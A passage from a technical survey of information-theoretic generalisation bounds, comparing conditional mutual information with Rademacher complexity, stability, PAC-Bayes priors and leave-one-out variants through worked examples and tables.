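The second inequality splits each Δᵢ into its two losses, each of which contributes one R.

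R measures how strongly the losses in a class can correlate with random noise. If the class can label the training points in every possible way, some classifier makes mistakes exactly where σᵢ = +1, so R is 1/2 and the bound is vacuous. If the class contains only one classifier, R is 0.

For thresholds, using R gives a tighter bound than counting. When some threshold t labels the data correctly, any other threshold errs on the points between it and t. The largest signed sum is then the highest value reached by either of two random walks, one to the left of t and one to the right, and R is about 0.8/√n. With 10,000 examples, the expected largest gap over all thresholds is at most 0.016, while the counting bound, √(2 ln N / n), is 0.045.

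The supremum is a worst case over the class, taken after the signs are known. The CMI proof keeps the sum f but evaluates it at the model the algorithm returns, and uses the information in that model to limit how well the model can match the signs. For the threshold learner in the previous section, the square-root CMI bound was 0.017, which does not improve on Rademacher complexity. The difference is clearer for a class that can fit every labeling, where the Rademacher bound is 1 for any algorithm, including one that ignores its data and has a CMI of zero.

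### The effect of replacing one training example

Stability proofs measure how much an algorithm's output changes when one training example changes, and they do not need a limit on the algorithm's class of models. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, trace the approach to Rogers and Wagner (1978), who studied the leave-one-out error. This is the average loss on each training example when the algorithm is trained on all the others. Rogers and Wagner bounded the variance of this error using the learned function's sensitivity to removing an example. Their method worked for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the closest training examples and have infinite VC dimension. Devroye and Wagner extended the results to other local methods in 1979.

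Bousquet and Elisseeff prove an identity for the expected gap itself. Let A(S) be the model trained on S, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set after a fresh example Z′ᵢ replaces Zᵢ. If the order of the examples does not affect the algorithm, then for every i

expected gap = E[ℓ(A(S), Z′ᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), Z′ᵢ)].

The first loss averages to the expected population risk, just as a ghost loss does. In the second loss, Z′ᵢ is one of the training examples. Because (S⁽ⁱ⁾, Z′ᵢ) has the same distribution as (S, Zᵢ), this loss averages to the expected loss on a training example, which is the expected empirical risk.

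The supersample identity for a single pair gives the same result. Fix the other n − 1 training examples, and let W₀ and W₁ be the models that the algorithm returns when the bit Uᵢ is 0 or 1. Averaging (−1)^{Uᵢ} Δᵢ over the bit gives

½[ℓ(W₀, Z_{i,1}) − ℓ(W₀, Z_{i,0})] + ½[ℓ(W₁, Z_{i,0}) − ℓ(W₁, Z_{i,1})].

Each bracket compares one model's losses on two examples. Now group the four losses by example instead:

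½[ℓ(W₀, Z_{i,1}) − ℓ(W₁, Z_{i,1})] + ½[ℓ(W₁, Z_{i,0}) − ℓ(W₀, Z_{i,0})].

Each bracket now compares two models' losses on one example. The two brackets have the same expectation because exchanging the candidates turns one into the other. If Z_{i,0} is the original example and Z_{i,1} is its replacement, taking the expectation gives exactly the stability identity.

This second grouping shows why the sample mean generalises well. Replacing one of n numbers moves their mean by only 1/n of the difference between the old number and the new one, and the identity gives an expected gap of 2σ²/n. The algorithm's CMI is still at its maximum, because an observer can tell the possible outputs apart however close together they are.

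To turn the identity into a bound, Bousquet and Elisseeff define *uniform stability*. An algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on every possible example by at most β. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β, and the expected gap is also at most 2β. They show that support vector machines, ridge regression and other methods satisfy this kind of condition.

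Weaker definitions of stability average the change, so the result depends on where the change is measured. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. If the labels are fair coin flips, its training error is 0 and its population risk is 1/2. Yet it is very stable when the change is measured at a fresh point, because removing a given training example can affect the prediction there only if that example was the nearest, which has probability 1/n. The stability identity gives the correct gap because it measures the change at the replaced example itself, where the prediction goes from a guess to a copied label.

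Bousquet and Elisseeff also limit the average squared gap. For losses in [0,1],

E[gap²] ≤ 1/(2n) + 3 E|ℓ(A(S), Zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), Zᵢ)|.

The term 1/(2n) remains even for a perfectly stable algorithm. It has the same role as the 2/n term in Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound of (3 CMI + 2)/n.

An advantage of uniform stability is that it readily gives high-probability guarantees. But stability is defined for a particular loss. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that post-processing the model may therefore destroy stability, though it preserves a low CMI.

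### PAC-Bayes priors that use ghost examples

PAC-Bayes papers call the algorithm's output distribution the *posterior* ρ and the reference distribution the *prior* π. The prior need not express anyone's beliefs about which model is correct. Audibert and Bousquet describe it as a technical device, and the bound is small when the prior gives high probability to the models that the algorithm tends to return. They quote a bound by McAllester (1999) that holds for all posteriors at once with probability at least 1 − δ. In it, the average gap under ρ is at most a constant times

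√((D(ρ‖π) + ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The KL penalty D(ρ‖π) grows as the posterior becomes more concentrated. Suppose a model has a single weight, with a normal prior of mean 0 and a normal posterior of mean 1, both with standard deviation s. The penalty is 1/(2s²), which is 50 nats for s = 0.1 and 5,000 nats for s = 0.01. For an algorithm that returns an exact real number, the penalty is infinite under any such prior.

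Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, cite a stronger negative result by Livni and Moran. For some class of finite VC dimension, every learner fails on some distribution that the class can label perfectly. On that distribution, either the KL penalty is arbitrarily large or the population risk is above 1/4, whatever the prior.

A prior that depends on the ghosts as well as the training examples avoids the problem. In *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis Bounds*, Catoni calls the ghosts a "shadow sample" and calls a prior "partially exchangeable" if it may depend on the whole pool but not on which member of each group was the training example. Jean-Yves Audibert's 2004 thesis introduced the name *almost exchangeable* for the version with pairs, where the prior must stay the same under all 2ⁿ ways of swapping members within the pairs.

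Let π_Z be an almost exchangeable prior. The proof rests on moving one average inside another:

E_Z E_U E_{w∼π_Z}[exp(t f(w, U))] = E_Z E_{w∼π_Z} E_U[exp(t f(w, U))] ≤ exp(t²/(2n)).

On the left-hand side, we flip the coins and then draw a model from the prior π_Z. Since π_Z does not depend on the flips, we can draw the model first instead. Each Δᵢ(w) is then a fixed number, so the cosh estimate from the previous section applies. If the prior depended on the flips, we could not swap the two averages.

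The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then replaces the prior with the posterior and adds the KL penalty:

expected gap ≤ √(2 E[D(ρ‖π_Z)] / n).

Catoni also recovers VC bounds from such a prior. Given a pool of 2n inputs, the prior assigns probability 1/N to one classifier for each of the N labelings that the class can produce. The algorithm may return a different classifier, but the one in the prior with the same labels has the same losses on all 2n candidates, so substituting it does not change f. The KL penalty is ln N, which is 9.9 nats for thresholds and 10,000 examples. The resulting bound on the expected gap is 0.045, the same as the counting argument gave. In this sense, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis proof already contains an almost exchangeable prior that is uniform over the labelings and does not depend on the algorithm.

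### Larger shadow samples

Catoni's shadow sample can be k times the size of the training set. The pool then has n rows, each with one training example and k shadow examples. The prior must stay the same when the examples in a row rotate. Different rows may have different distributions, since the proof never moves an example to another row.

Using more ghost examples makes the error on the shadow sample less noisy, but the class then has more points to label, which increases the KL penalty. Catoni's numerical example has 1,000 training examples, a VC dimension of 10 and a training error of 0.2. With 99% probability, the error on the shadow sample is at most 0.510 with one ghost per training example and 0.487 with four. The same formula gives a looser bound with thirty ghosts per training example than with one.

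Catoni's later monograph, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), uses a different inequality that benefits more from a large shadow sample. The bound on the shadow error falls from 0.539 with one ghost per example to 0.409 with 15 to 17. A more specialised proof for one ghost and identically distributed data lowers the first figure to 0.445, which closes most of the gap. For the error on new data, the monograph's best bound is 0.421, compared with 0.61 from the older formula by Vapnik that Catoni set out to improve. Random guessing between two labels has an error of 0.5, so in this example the older bound does not show that the classifier does better than chance.

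The shadow sample is sometimes real. For example, a company might have a batch of unlabelled documents to classify and be able to look at all of them before choosing a classifier. Catoni follows Vapnik in calling this setting *transductive*. An analyst can then calculate a prior from the actual inputs, but if the shadow sample is hypothetical, the analyst has to average the penalty over possible samples.

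Haghifam and colleagues later also considered larger pools for CMI. Using k ghost examples for each training example, instead of one, raises the upper bound on CMI from n ln 2 to n ln(k + 1). For an algorithm that chooses among finitely many models, CMI approaches I(W; S) as k grows.

### CMI as the smallest expected penalty

For a given algorithm and data distribution, one almost exchangeable prior is better than all others. Fix the supersample and average the posteriors that the algorithm would produce from all 2ⁿ possible selections. Call this average ρ̄_Z. Then for any almost exchangeable prior

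E[D(ρ‖π_Z)] = CMI + E[D(ρ̄_Z‖π_Z)].

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when the prior is ρ̄_Z. So CMI is the expected KL penalty under the best prior, and any other prior increases that penalty by exactly the divergence between the two priors.

For example, suppose there is a single pair, and a deterministic algorithm returns one model if the bit is 0 and a different one if it is 1. The best prior gives each model probability 1/2, and the penalty is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. A prior with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an average penalty of 1.204 nats. The extra 0.511 nats is the divergence of a fair coin from a 90–10 coin.

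The example also shows why the penalty can be finite for deterministic algorithms. Such an algorithm can produce at most 2ⁿ different models from a given supersample, even if their parameters are real numbers. Grünwald and colleagues note that a prior can spread its probability over just those models.

Most of this was known by 2007. Catoni's monograph gives the same decomposition for ordinary priors, where the smallest possible penalty is the mutual information between model and sample. Catoni and Audibert had also each used the expected KL penalty under almost exchangeable priors. According to Grünwald and colleagues, neither connected that penalty to conditional mutual information.

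### Priors built from part of the training set

The closest predecessor of CMI in the information-theoretic literature has no ghosts at all. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, choose a random subset J of m training examples and calculate the prior from those examples alone. The other n − m examples are independent of the prior, so the ordinary mutual-information argument applies to them. Every example is equally likely to be among these n − m, so averaging over the choice of J gives a bound for the whole training set. For losses in [0,1],

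expected gap ≤ √(E[D(ρ‖π_J)] / (2(n − m))).

A larger subset makes the output easier to predict and lowers the penalty, but it also shrinks the denominator. Negrea and colleagues found that m = n − 1 was best in their applications. The prior then only has to account for the effect of the one remaining example.

Suppose an algorithm returns the mean of 1,000 numbers with variance 1, plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.01. The mean of 999 of them predicts the output well, because the last number shifts the mean by only about 0.001. With a normal prior centred on that prediction, the average penalty is 0.005 nats and, for a loss in [0,1], the bound is 0.05. If the noise has standard deviation 0.001 instead, the penalty is 0.5 nats and the bound is 0.5. Without noise the penalty is infinite, because the last number could have been any real number.

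If the last number were paired with a ghost, there would be only two possibilities, so the penalty would be at most ln 2 even without noise. An almost exchangeable prior may depend on every candidate but not on which ones the algorithm trained on. A prior like the one in the 2019 paper depends on fewer examples, but the analyst knows that all of them were used for training.

Negrea and colleagues developed their bounds for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that follows gradients from small random batches and adds Gaussian noise at each step. The noise keeps the penalty finite. A prior calculated from the other examples can predict most of each step, so the penalty depends on how much the gradients differ between examples. In their experiments, this difference was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared size of the gradients, which earlier bounds had used.

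### The influences that Steinke and Zakynthinou name

Steinke and Zakynthinou name ghost-sample symmetrisation as an inspiration for both the definition and the terminology of CMI. They also describe the work on mutual information, including that of Russo and Zou and of Xu and Raginsky, as "the inspiration and starting point" for their own.

Steinke and Zakynthinou call the random-subset approach in Negrea and colleagues' 2019 paper very similar to their definition of CMI, although neither set of bounds implies the other. Negrea and colleagues compute a separate information value for each outcome of the subset, take the square root of each, and then average. Haghifam and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, soon combined this technique with the supersample.

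Steinke and Zakynthinou discuss PAC-Bayes and stability as related approaches. They also propose a variant of CMI that takes the loss into account, so that results can carry over between stability and CMI. They made the connection with Catoni's and Audibert's priors explicit a year later, in a paper with Grünwald.

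## Choosing what to observe about the trained model, and which inequality to apply

The proof of the square-root CMI bound uses the model only through the loss differences Δᵢ, but the bound's information term is computed from the full weights. An analyst can therefore replace the weights in that term with something smaller that still determines the gap. The inequality that turns the information term into a bound on the gap can be chosen separately.

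### From weights to rounded losses

Imagine again an observer who tries to guess the selection bits. Each of the following versions gives the observer less to work with than the full weights:

- *Predictions.* The observer sees the model's outputs on the candidates. Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced this version in 2021, according to Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*.
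- *Losses.* The observer sees only how large the loss is on each candidate. This is evaluated CMI, the loss-based variant that Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed. Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, apply it to one pair at a time.
- *Loss differences.* Wang and Mao keep only Δᵢ, one number per pair.
- *Binarised losses.* Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, take one loss from the pair and round it to 0 or 1 at random. A loss of 0.2 becomes 1 with probability 0.2, so the averages stay the same.

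The first three steps follow from the data-processing inequality. Fix the supersample. The weights determine the predictions Fᵢ on pair i, the predictions and the known labels determine the two losses Lᵢ = (L_{i,0}, L_{i,1}), and the losses determine their difference. Each quantity depends on the bit only through the one before it, so

I(Δᵢ; Uᵢ | Z) ≤ I(Lᵢ; Uᵢ | Z) ≤ I(Fᵢ; Uᵢ | Z) ≤ I(W; Uᵢ | Z).

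A ten-class classifier has 100 possible pairs of predicted labels, but only four possible pairs of 0–1 losses and three possible differences between the two losses. Hellström and Durisi note that bounds based on weights tend to grow as training continues, while the bound of Harutyunyan and colleagues stays stable.

Wang and Mao then stop conditioning on the supersample. An observer who sees the weights needs at least one candidate to calculate a loss, but one who sees the loss difference Δᵢ needs only the bit Uᵢ to calculate the signed difference (−1)^{Uᵢ}Δᵢ, so the proof works without the candidates. Because the bit is independent of the supersample Z, removing the conditioning cannot increase the information: I(Δᵢ; Uᵢ) ≤ I(Δᵢ; Uᵢ | Z).

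*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the step to binarised losses to data processing, but a rounded single loss cannot be computed from the difference Δ of two losses. The ordering is still correct, because Δ is enough to simulate the rounded loss. Let s(|Δ|) be the average of (training loss + ghost loss)/2 over pairs with absolute difference |Δ|, and toss a coin that lands 1 with probability s(|Δ|) − Δ/2. This is a valid probability because both losses lie in [0,1]. It equals the expected training loss when averaged over cases where the first candidate is the training example, and the expected ghost loss when averaged over cases where it is the ghost. The rounded loss has the same two probabilities, so it carries exactly as much information about the bit as the coin does. Since the coin depends on the bit only through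 Δ, that is at most the information Δ carries.

To see how much each step can help, suppose the loss on a ghost example is always 0.2, and the loss on a training example is 0.1 with probability 3/4 and 0.3 otherwise. The expected gap between the two losses is 0.05.

| What the observer sees | Information about the bit (nats) | Square-root bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One loss or both | 0.693 | 1.18 |
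| The loss difference | 0.131 | 0.51 |
| One loss, rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.0022 | 0.066 |

A single loss reveals the bit because only ghosts have a loss of exactly 0.2. The loss difference is either 0.1 or −0.1, which is weaker evidence. After rounding, the observer sees a 1 about 15% of the time for training examples and 20% for ghosts, and can learn very little from one result. For some convex problems, however, the loss differences of every sufficiently accurate learner must reveal a constant fraction of the bits, as Yueksel (2026) proves in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*.

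The smaller terms apply to fewer loss functions. CMI bounds the gap for every loss in [0,1], and prediction-based information does so for every loss that depends on the model only through those predictions. Lu and colleagues point out that a loss-based term holds for only one loss function. Suppose a classifier labels every candidate correctly but is more confident on the training examples. Its 0–1 losses are all zero and carry no information. Its cross-entropy losses depend on confidence and could still identify every training example, so the zero information from the 0–1 losses does not bound the cross-entropy gap.

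### Sharper bounds that keep the weights

An analyst who needs a guarantee for every loss can keep the weights and reduce the information in other ways. Haghifam and colleagues consider one selection bit at a time:

|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2 I(W; Uᵢ | Z)).

The bits are independent, so by the chain rule the single-bit terms add up to at most the CMI. They can add up to less. For example, if a model reveals only whether the first two bits are equal, the CMI is ln 2 but every single-bit term is zero.

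Taking the square root separately for each bit also tightens the bound. In the earlier example, the model reveals the bits for 100 of the 10,000 training examples and nothing about the rest. Taking the square root of the total gave a bound of 0.118. The new sum has 100 terms of √(2 ln 2) and 9,900 zeros, which gives a bound of 0.0118. The true gap is at most 0.01.

The next step is to tell the observer less about the supersample. Zhou, Tian and Liu (2022) condition only on the pair in question, and Dong and colleagues condition on just one candidate from it. Both changes lower the information for the same reason. The hidden candidates are independent of the bit, so revealing them can only help the observer. For the second step, the chain rule gives

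I(W; Uᵢ | Z_{i,0}) ≤ I(W, Z_{i,1}; Uᵢ | Z_{i,0}) = I(W; Uᵢ | Z_{i,0}, Z_{i,1}).

No further step of this kind is possible. If the observer knows none of the candidates, I(W; Uᵢ) is always zero, because the training set has the same distribution for either value of the bit.

The sample mean, whose CMI is the maximum n ln 2, shows how much these steps matter. For the mean of 1,000 standard normal numbers, the information about one bit is approximately as follows:

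| What the observer sees | Candidates the observer knows | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The mean | All 2,000 | 0.693 |
| The mean | One pair | 0.00025 |
| The mean | One candidate from the pair | 0.000125 |
| The difference between the pair's squared losses | None | 0.0000005 |

In the second and third rows, the other 999 numbers are noise that hides the effect of a single example. These values are about 1/(4n) and 1/(8n), so their square roots shrink like 1/√n, while the true gap shrinks like 1/n. The last value is about 1/(2n²), so its square root also shrinks like 1/n. If the observer knew the supersample, the same loss difference would reveal the whole bit, because the observer could solve for the mean.

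CMI never exceeds I(W; S). Similarly, the information about the bit given the pair never exceeds I(W; Sᵢ), the per-example measure of Bu and colleagues, where Sᵢ is the i-th training example. As before, the larger constant in the conditional square-root bounds can cancel the advantage of the smaller information term.

### A learner with one training example

Dong and colleagues illustrate their refinement with the smallest possible case, in which the data are one pair of fair random bits and the model W is the training bit. Their paper gives the loss as 1 when w = z, but the risks they report are correct only if the loss is 1 when w ≠ z. The training loss is then 0, the population risk is 0.5 and the gap is 0.5. With the printed loss, the gap would be −0.5.

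An observer who knows both candidates learns the selection bit whenever the candidates differ, which happens half the time, so the information is (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.347 nats. An observer who knows only the first candidate sees a model that differs from it a quarter of the time, and can then tell that the second candidate was the training example. In the other three quarters, the first candidate was the training example with probability 2/3. Averaged over both cases, the information is 0.216 nats.

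| Information term | Value (nats) | Square-root bound on the gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| I(W; U₁ given both candidates) | 0.347 | 0.833 |
| I(W; U₁ given one candidate) | 0.216 | 0.657 |
| I(W; S), no conditioning | 0.693 | 0.589 |

The refinement improves the conditional bound from 0.833 to 0.657, but the oldest bound, √(I(W; S)/(2n)), is tighter than both. Dong and colleagues describe their bound as strictly tighter than all earlier weight-based bounds, although in their proof they compare only the information terms and leave out the constants.

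Other inequalities are exact here. Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound for zero training error, CMI/(n ln 2), gives 0.5 from 0.347 nats, and the Jensen–Shannon inequality described next gives 0.5 from 0.216 nats.

### Four inequalities

Let p be the expected empirical risk, q the expected population risk and m = (p + q)/2 their midpoint. Let Iᵢ be the information about bit i and Ī its average over the pairs. The *binary KL divergence* is the KL divergence between two coins with probabilities a and b of landing heads:

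d(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The main inequalities for losses in [0,1] are:

- *Square root:* |q − p| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2Iᵢ).
- *Linear, or fast-rate:* q ≤ ap + bĪ, for suitable constants a > 1 and b.
- *Binary KL:* d(p‖m) ≤ Ī.
- *Binary Jensen–Shannon:* ½ d(p‖m) + ½ d(q‖m) ≤ Ī.

The last two limit q only indirectly, so an analyst inserts p and Ī and finds the largest q that satisfies the inequality.

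The name "fast-rate" refers to the missing square root. If the training error is zero and the total information stays constant as n grows, the linear bound shrinks like 1/n and the square-root bound like 1/√n. For information in both losses of a pair, Hellström and Durisi allow any a and b = 1/γ for which

γ(1 − a) + (e^γ − 1 − γ)(1 + a²) ≤ 0.

Steinke and Zakynthinou's constants, 2 and 3, satisfy this condition. When the training error is zero, the separate bound q ≤ Ī/ln 2 is tighter.

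Loss differences do not work for a linear bound, because they do not determine a weighted difference such as "ghost loss minus twice the training loss". If the training loss is 0.2 and the ghost loss is 0.5, the weighted difference is 0.1. If they are 0.6 and 0.9, the loss difference is still 0.3, but the weighted difference is −0.3. Wang and Mao therefore use the information in a single loss, I(L_{i,0}; Uᵢ). Their linear bound holds with b = 2/t whenever e^t + e^{−at} ≤ 2. The condition keeps the average of e^{tL} and e^{−atL} at or below 1 for every loss L in [0,1], so the logarithm in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality is at most zero.

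The Jensen–Shannon bound of Dong and colleagues needs only one of the two losses used in the binary KL bound of Hellström and Durisi. The left side of the Jensen–Shannon inequality is at least (q − p)²/2, so the gap is at most √(2Ī). This improves Wang and Mao's square-root bound for single losses, which has an extra factor of 2 in front.

The following table applies the inequalities to three classifiers whose error on new data is ten percentage points above their training error. The table covers the case where mistakes on the two candidates of a pair are independent and the observer does not know the supersample. The last five rows give upper limits on q, calculated using the best allowed constants for the linear bounds.

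| | Errors of 0% and 10% | Errors of 5% and 15% | Errors of 40% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in both losses, or in their difference (nats) | 0.0693 | 0.0285 | 0.0101 |
| Information in one loss (nats) | 0.0360 | 0.0145 | 0.0051 |
| Square root, loss difference | 0.372 | 0.289 | 0.542 |
| Linear, both losses | 0.100 | 0.173 | 0.541 |
| Binary KL, both losses | 0.134 | 0.189 | 0.541 |
| Linear, one loss | 0.104 | 0.157 | 0.538 |
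| Jensen–Shannon, one loss | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.500 |

At zero training error, the linear bound for both losses is exact. Wang and Mao prove this in general for 0–1 loss, showing that the population risk then equals the average loss-difference information divided by ln 2. When the training error is close to zero but nonzero, binary KL can give a tighter bound than the linear bound of Hellström and Durisi. With a training error of 1% and 0.05 nats per pair, binary KL limits q to about 0.146 and the linear bound limits it to about 0.161. At high training error, the first four inequalities give almost the same result.

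With the same average information Ī, the binary KL bound is never looser than √(2Ī), because d(p‖m) is at least (q − p)²/2. But the square-root bound can be tighter when the information is concentrated in a few pairs, because it takes the root for each pair before averaging. Suppose a model has a training error of 40% and reveals 100 of its 10,000 training examples. The binary KL bound on the gap is then 0.117, about ten times the square-root bound of 0.0118.

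The square-root bound also did well in experiments by Wang and Mao with linear classifiers on Gaussian data. When the classes were separable and the training error was zero, the linear bounds were tighter. With two overlapping classes, the square-root bounds were tighter than the binary KL bound. With ten overlapping classes, the binary KL bound was always vacuous, and only the square-root bound with unconditional loss-difference information stayed below 1 at every sample size. The binary KL bound here conditioned on the supersample, so its information term was larger.

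### Other measures of dependence

Mutual information is one of many ways to measure how far two variables are from being independent. *f-information* replaces the KL divergence in its definition with

D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(P(X)/Q(X))],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x ln x gives mutual information, and f(x) = ½|x − 1| gives a measure based on total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities.

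Wang and Mao used this framework in 2024 to obtain bounds that depend on the typical size of the loss differences instead of their worst case. One of these bounds, which Dong and colleagues restate, still uses mutual information:

|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2 (E[Δᵢ²] + |E[(−1)^{Uᵢ}Δᵢ]|) I(Δᵢ; Uᵢ)).

For the classifier with errors of 5% and 15%, this lowers the limit on q from 0.289 to 0.178. However, the bound contains the expected signed difference, which equals the gap when all pairs behave alike. Other bounds from the same paper use Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon versions of the information.

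Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α*, study a family of measures with an adjustable exponent α ≥ 1:

V_α(A; B) = E_B[(E_A |P(B|A)/P(B) − 1|^α)^{1/α}].

Here the inner average treats A and B as independent. At α = 1, the measure is twice the total variation between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. Larger values of α give more weight to large deviations and can work with losses of infinite variance.

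The exponent α makes no difference for a single selection bit. If A is a fair bit, the ratios P(B|A)/P(B) for its two values average to 1, so they deviate from 1 by equal amounts in opposite directions. The inner average equals that amount for every α. The choice of what to observe matters much more. In the paper's experiments with clipped cross-entropy on handwritten digits, the bound based on loss differences was 7.4 to 28.4 times the measured gap, while the versions with rounded losses were close to the gap.

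### What an exact bound explains

Dong and colleagues prove that the Jensen–Shannon inequality becomes an equality for 0–1 loss:

½ d(p‖m) + ½ d(q‖m) = (1/n) Σᵢ I(L_{i,0}; Uᵢ).

With rounding, the same holds for any loss in [0,1]. The theorem assumes that the algorithm treats all positions in the training set alike, and that the expected empirical risk does not exceed the expected population risk, so that the equation has only one admissible solution for q.

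Both assumptions are necessary. With a training error of 5% and information of 0.0145 nats, q could be 15% or about 0.17%, and the second assumption rules out the lower value. To see why the first is needed, suppose a learner's training error is 0% on the first half of its examples and 10% on the second half, and its population error is 15%. The average training error is still 5%, but the average information rises to 0.029 nats, and solving the equation gives 20.6% instead of 15%. Shuffling the examples before training would fix this.

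The proof, which Lu and colleagues write out as a calculation about a noisy communication channel, is short. The observer learns whether the model makes a mistake on the candidate Z_{i,0}. If this candidate is the training example, the probability of a mistake is p, and if it is the ghost, the probability is q. Before knowing the bit, the probability is m. With h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) for the entropy of a coin, the information is

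h(m) − ½ h(p) − ½ h(q).

The two divergences on the left-hand side of the theorem expand to the same expression. For errors of 5% and 15%, its value is 0.3251 − ½(0.1985 + 0.4227) = 0.0145 nats.

An obvious objection is that this calculation is circular. The 0.0145 nats depend only on the two error rates, so anyone who can compute the information exactly already knows the population risk. The total-variation version shows this clearly, because the information there is |q − p|/2 and, by the theorem of Dong and colleagues, the absolute gap is twice that, or |q − p|.

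The objection also affects the evidence offered for the bound. In experiments with linear classifiers, a small convolutional network and a pretrained ResNet-50, the Jensen–Shannon bound coincided with the measured error. But the information estimate used the same training and ghost losses as the measurement, so with 0–1 or rounded losses the two agree by arithmetic. Dong and colleagues also point to a gradient-descent problem from 2023 in which the gap vanishes as n grows but other loss-based bounds do not. The rounded-loss bound does vanish there, as any exact function of the two risks must, but it does not explain why gradient descent has a small gap on that problem.

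One reply is that the equality also lets the gap be read as a measure of how well the model's mistakes reveal which examples it was trained on. Someone who sees whether the model errs on one candidate, and guesses "ghost" after a mistake and "training example" otherwise, is right with probability ½ + (q − p)/2. If the model errs on p = 5% of training examples and q = 15% of ghosts, that is 55%. Lu and colleagues add that exact formulas for different kinds of supersample must agree on q, so an analyst can choose whichever information term is easier to calculate. This helps only if the calculation does not require knowing q.

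The best reply is that the equality shows where a proof is loose. An analyst rarely computes the information exactly. More often, an argument about the algorithm, such as how much noise it adds, bounds the information from above without reference to q. By the data-processing inequality, this bound also applies to the rounded losses, and the Jensen–Shannon inequality converts it into a bound on the population risk. The conversion from rounded-loss information is exact, so any remaining slack comes from the bound on the information. This use of the theorem is not circular, but the explanation for generalisation comes from the argument about the algorithm.

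Exactness for one information term does not make an inequality the best choice for another. Suppose an argument of this kind shows that the CMI is at most 69.3 nats for 10,000 examples, and the training error is 5%. The different inequalities then give these limits on the expected population risk:

| Inequality | Limit on population risk |
|---|---|
| Linear, best constants from Hellström and Durisi | 0.098 |
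| Binary KL | 0.110 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.114 |
| Linear, constants 2 and 3 | 0.121 |
| Square root of the total | 0.168 |

The Jensen–Shannon bound is no longer the tightest. A limit on CMI covers the information in both losses of every pair, and the first two inequalities use all of it. The Jensen–Shannon bound uses only one rounded loss, which typically carries about half as much information, so the limit is about twice as large as it needs to be for this bound.

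## Choosing how the training examples are selected

A supersample can also be divided into training examples and ghosts without using pairs. In general, a random rule selects n of n + m candidates for training, leaving m as ghosts. The selection must not depend on the candidates' values, so that the ghosts are new data for the model. Every candidate must also have the same chance of selection, n/(n + m). Each candidate then has an average weight of 1/(n + m) in both the mean training loss and the mean ghost loss. For a model that does not depend on the selection, the difference between the two means therefore averages to zero, as it does with random signs for pairs.

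The reference distribution in the proof must have the same symmetry. *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* (Kavian, Chor and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes almost exchangeable priors from priors that stay the same under any reordering of the 2n candidates. Pairs require only almost exchangeable priors, the less restrictive kind, which leaves more priors to choose from and so can lower the KL penalty. In the paper's setting, K clients each train a model on their own data and a server averages the models. Each client has its own n pairs, and the data distribution can differ between clients, as it can between rows in Catoni's pool. The expected gap, averaged over clients, is at most √(2E/n), where E is the average CMI of the clients' own models.

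### Leaving out one example

Two papers from 2022 reduce the ghosts to a single example: Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, and Rammal, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization*. Draw n + 1 candidates, pick an index U uniformly at random, and train on everything except Z_U. The signed difference becomes

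expected gap = E[ℓ(W, Z_U) − (1/n) Σ_{i≠U} ℓ(W, Zᵢ)].

The expression in brackets equals (n + 1)/n times the difference between the ghost's loss and the average loss over the whole pool. For a fixed model, the only random quantity is therefore the loss at a random index, which lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma and the Donsker–Varadhan inequality then give the bound of Rammal and colleagues:

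|expected gap| ≤ ((n + 1)/n) √(I(W; U | Z) / 2).

Haghifam and colleagues prove a bound of √(2I), which is about twice as large for the same amount of information, but their I measures only the information about U contained in the losses.

Unlike the bound for pairs, this one does not divide the information by n under the square root. The information is about a single index, so it is at most ln(n + 1), or 9.2 nats for 10,000 examples. At that maximum the bound is 2.1, which is vacuous. The bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if the model contains less than 0.02 nats of information about which candidate is missing.

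Classifiers with no training errors have a much better bound. If L is the list of losses on all n + 1 candidates, Haghifam and colleagues prove that

expected population risk ≤ I(L; U | Z) / ln(n + 1),

which can never exceed 1. For 0–1 loss and a deterministic learner, it is easy to see how tight this is. Let N = n + 1, and suppose that k of the N candidates are ones the classifier gets wrong when they are left out. The fraction R = k/N is the leave-one-out error, which averages to the expected population risk. With probability R the classifier makes a mistake, which can only be on the ghost and so identifies U. Otherwise all the losses are zero. The information for this pool is

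R ln N − (1 − R) ln(1 − R).

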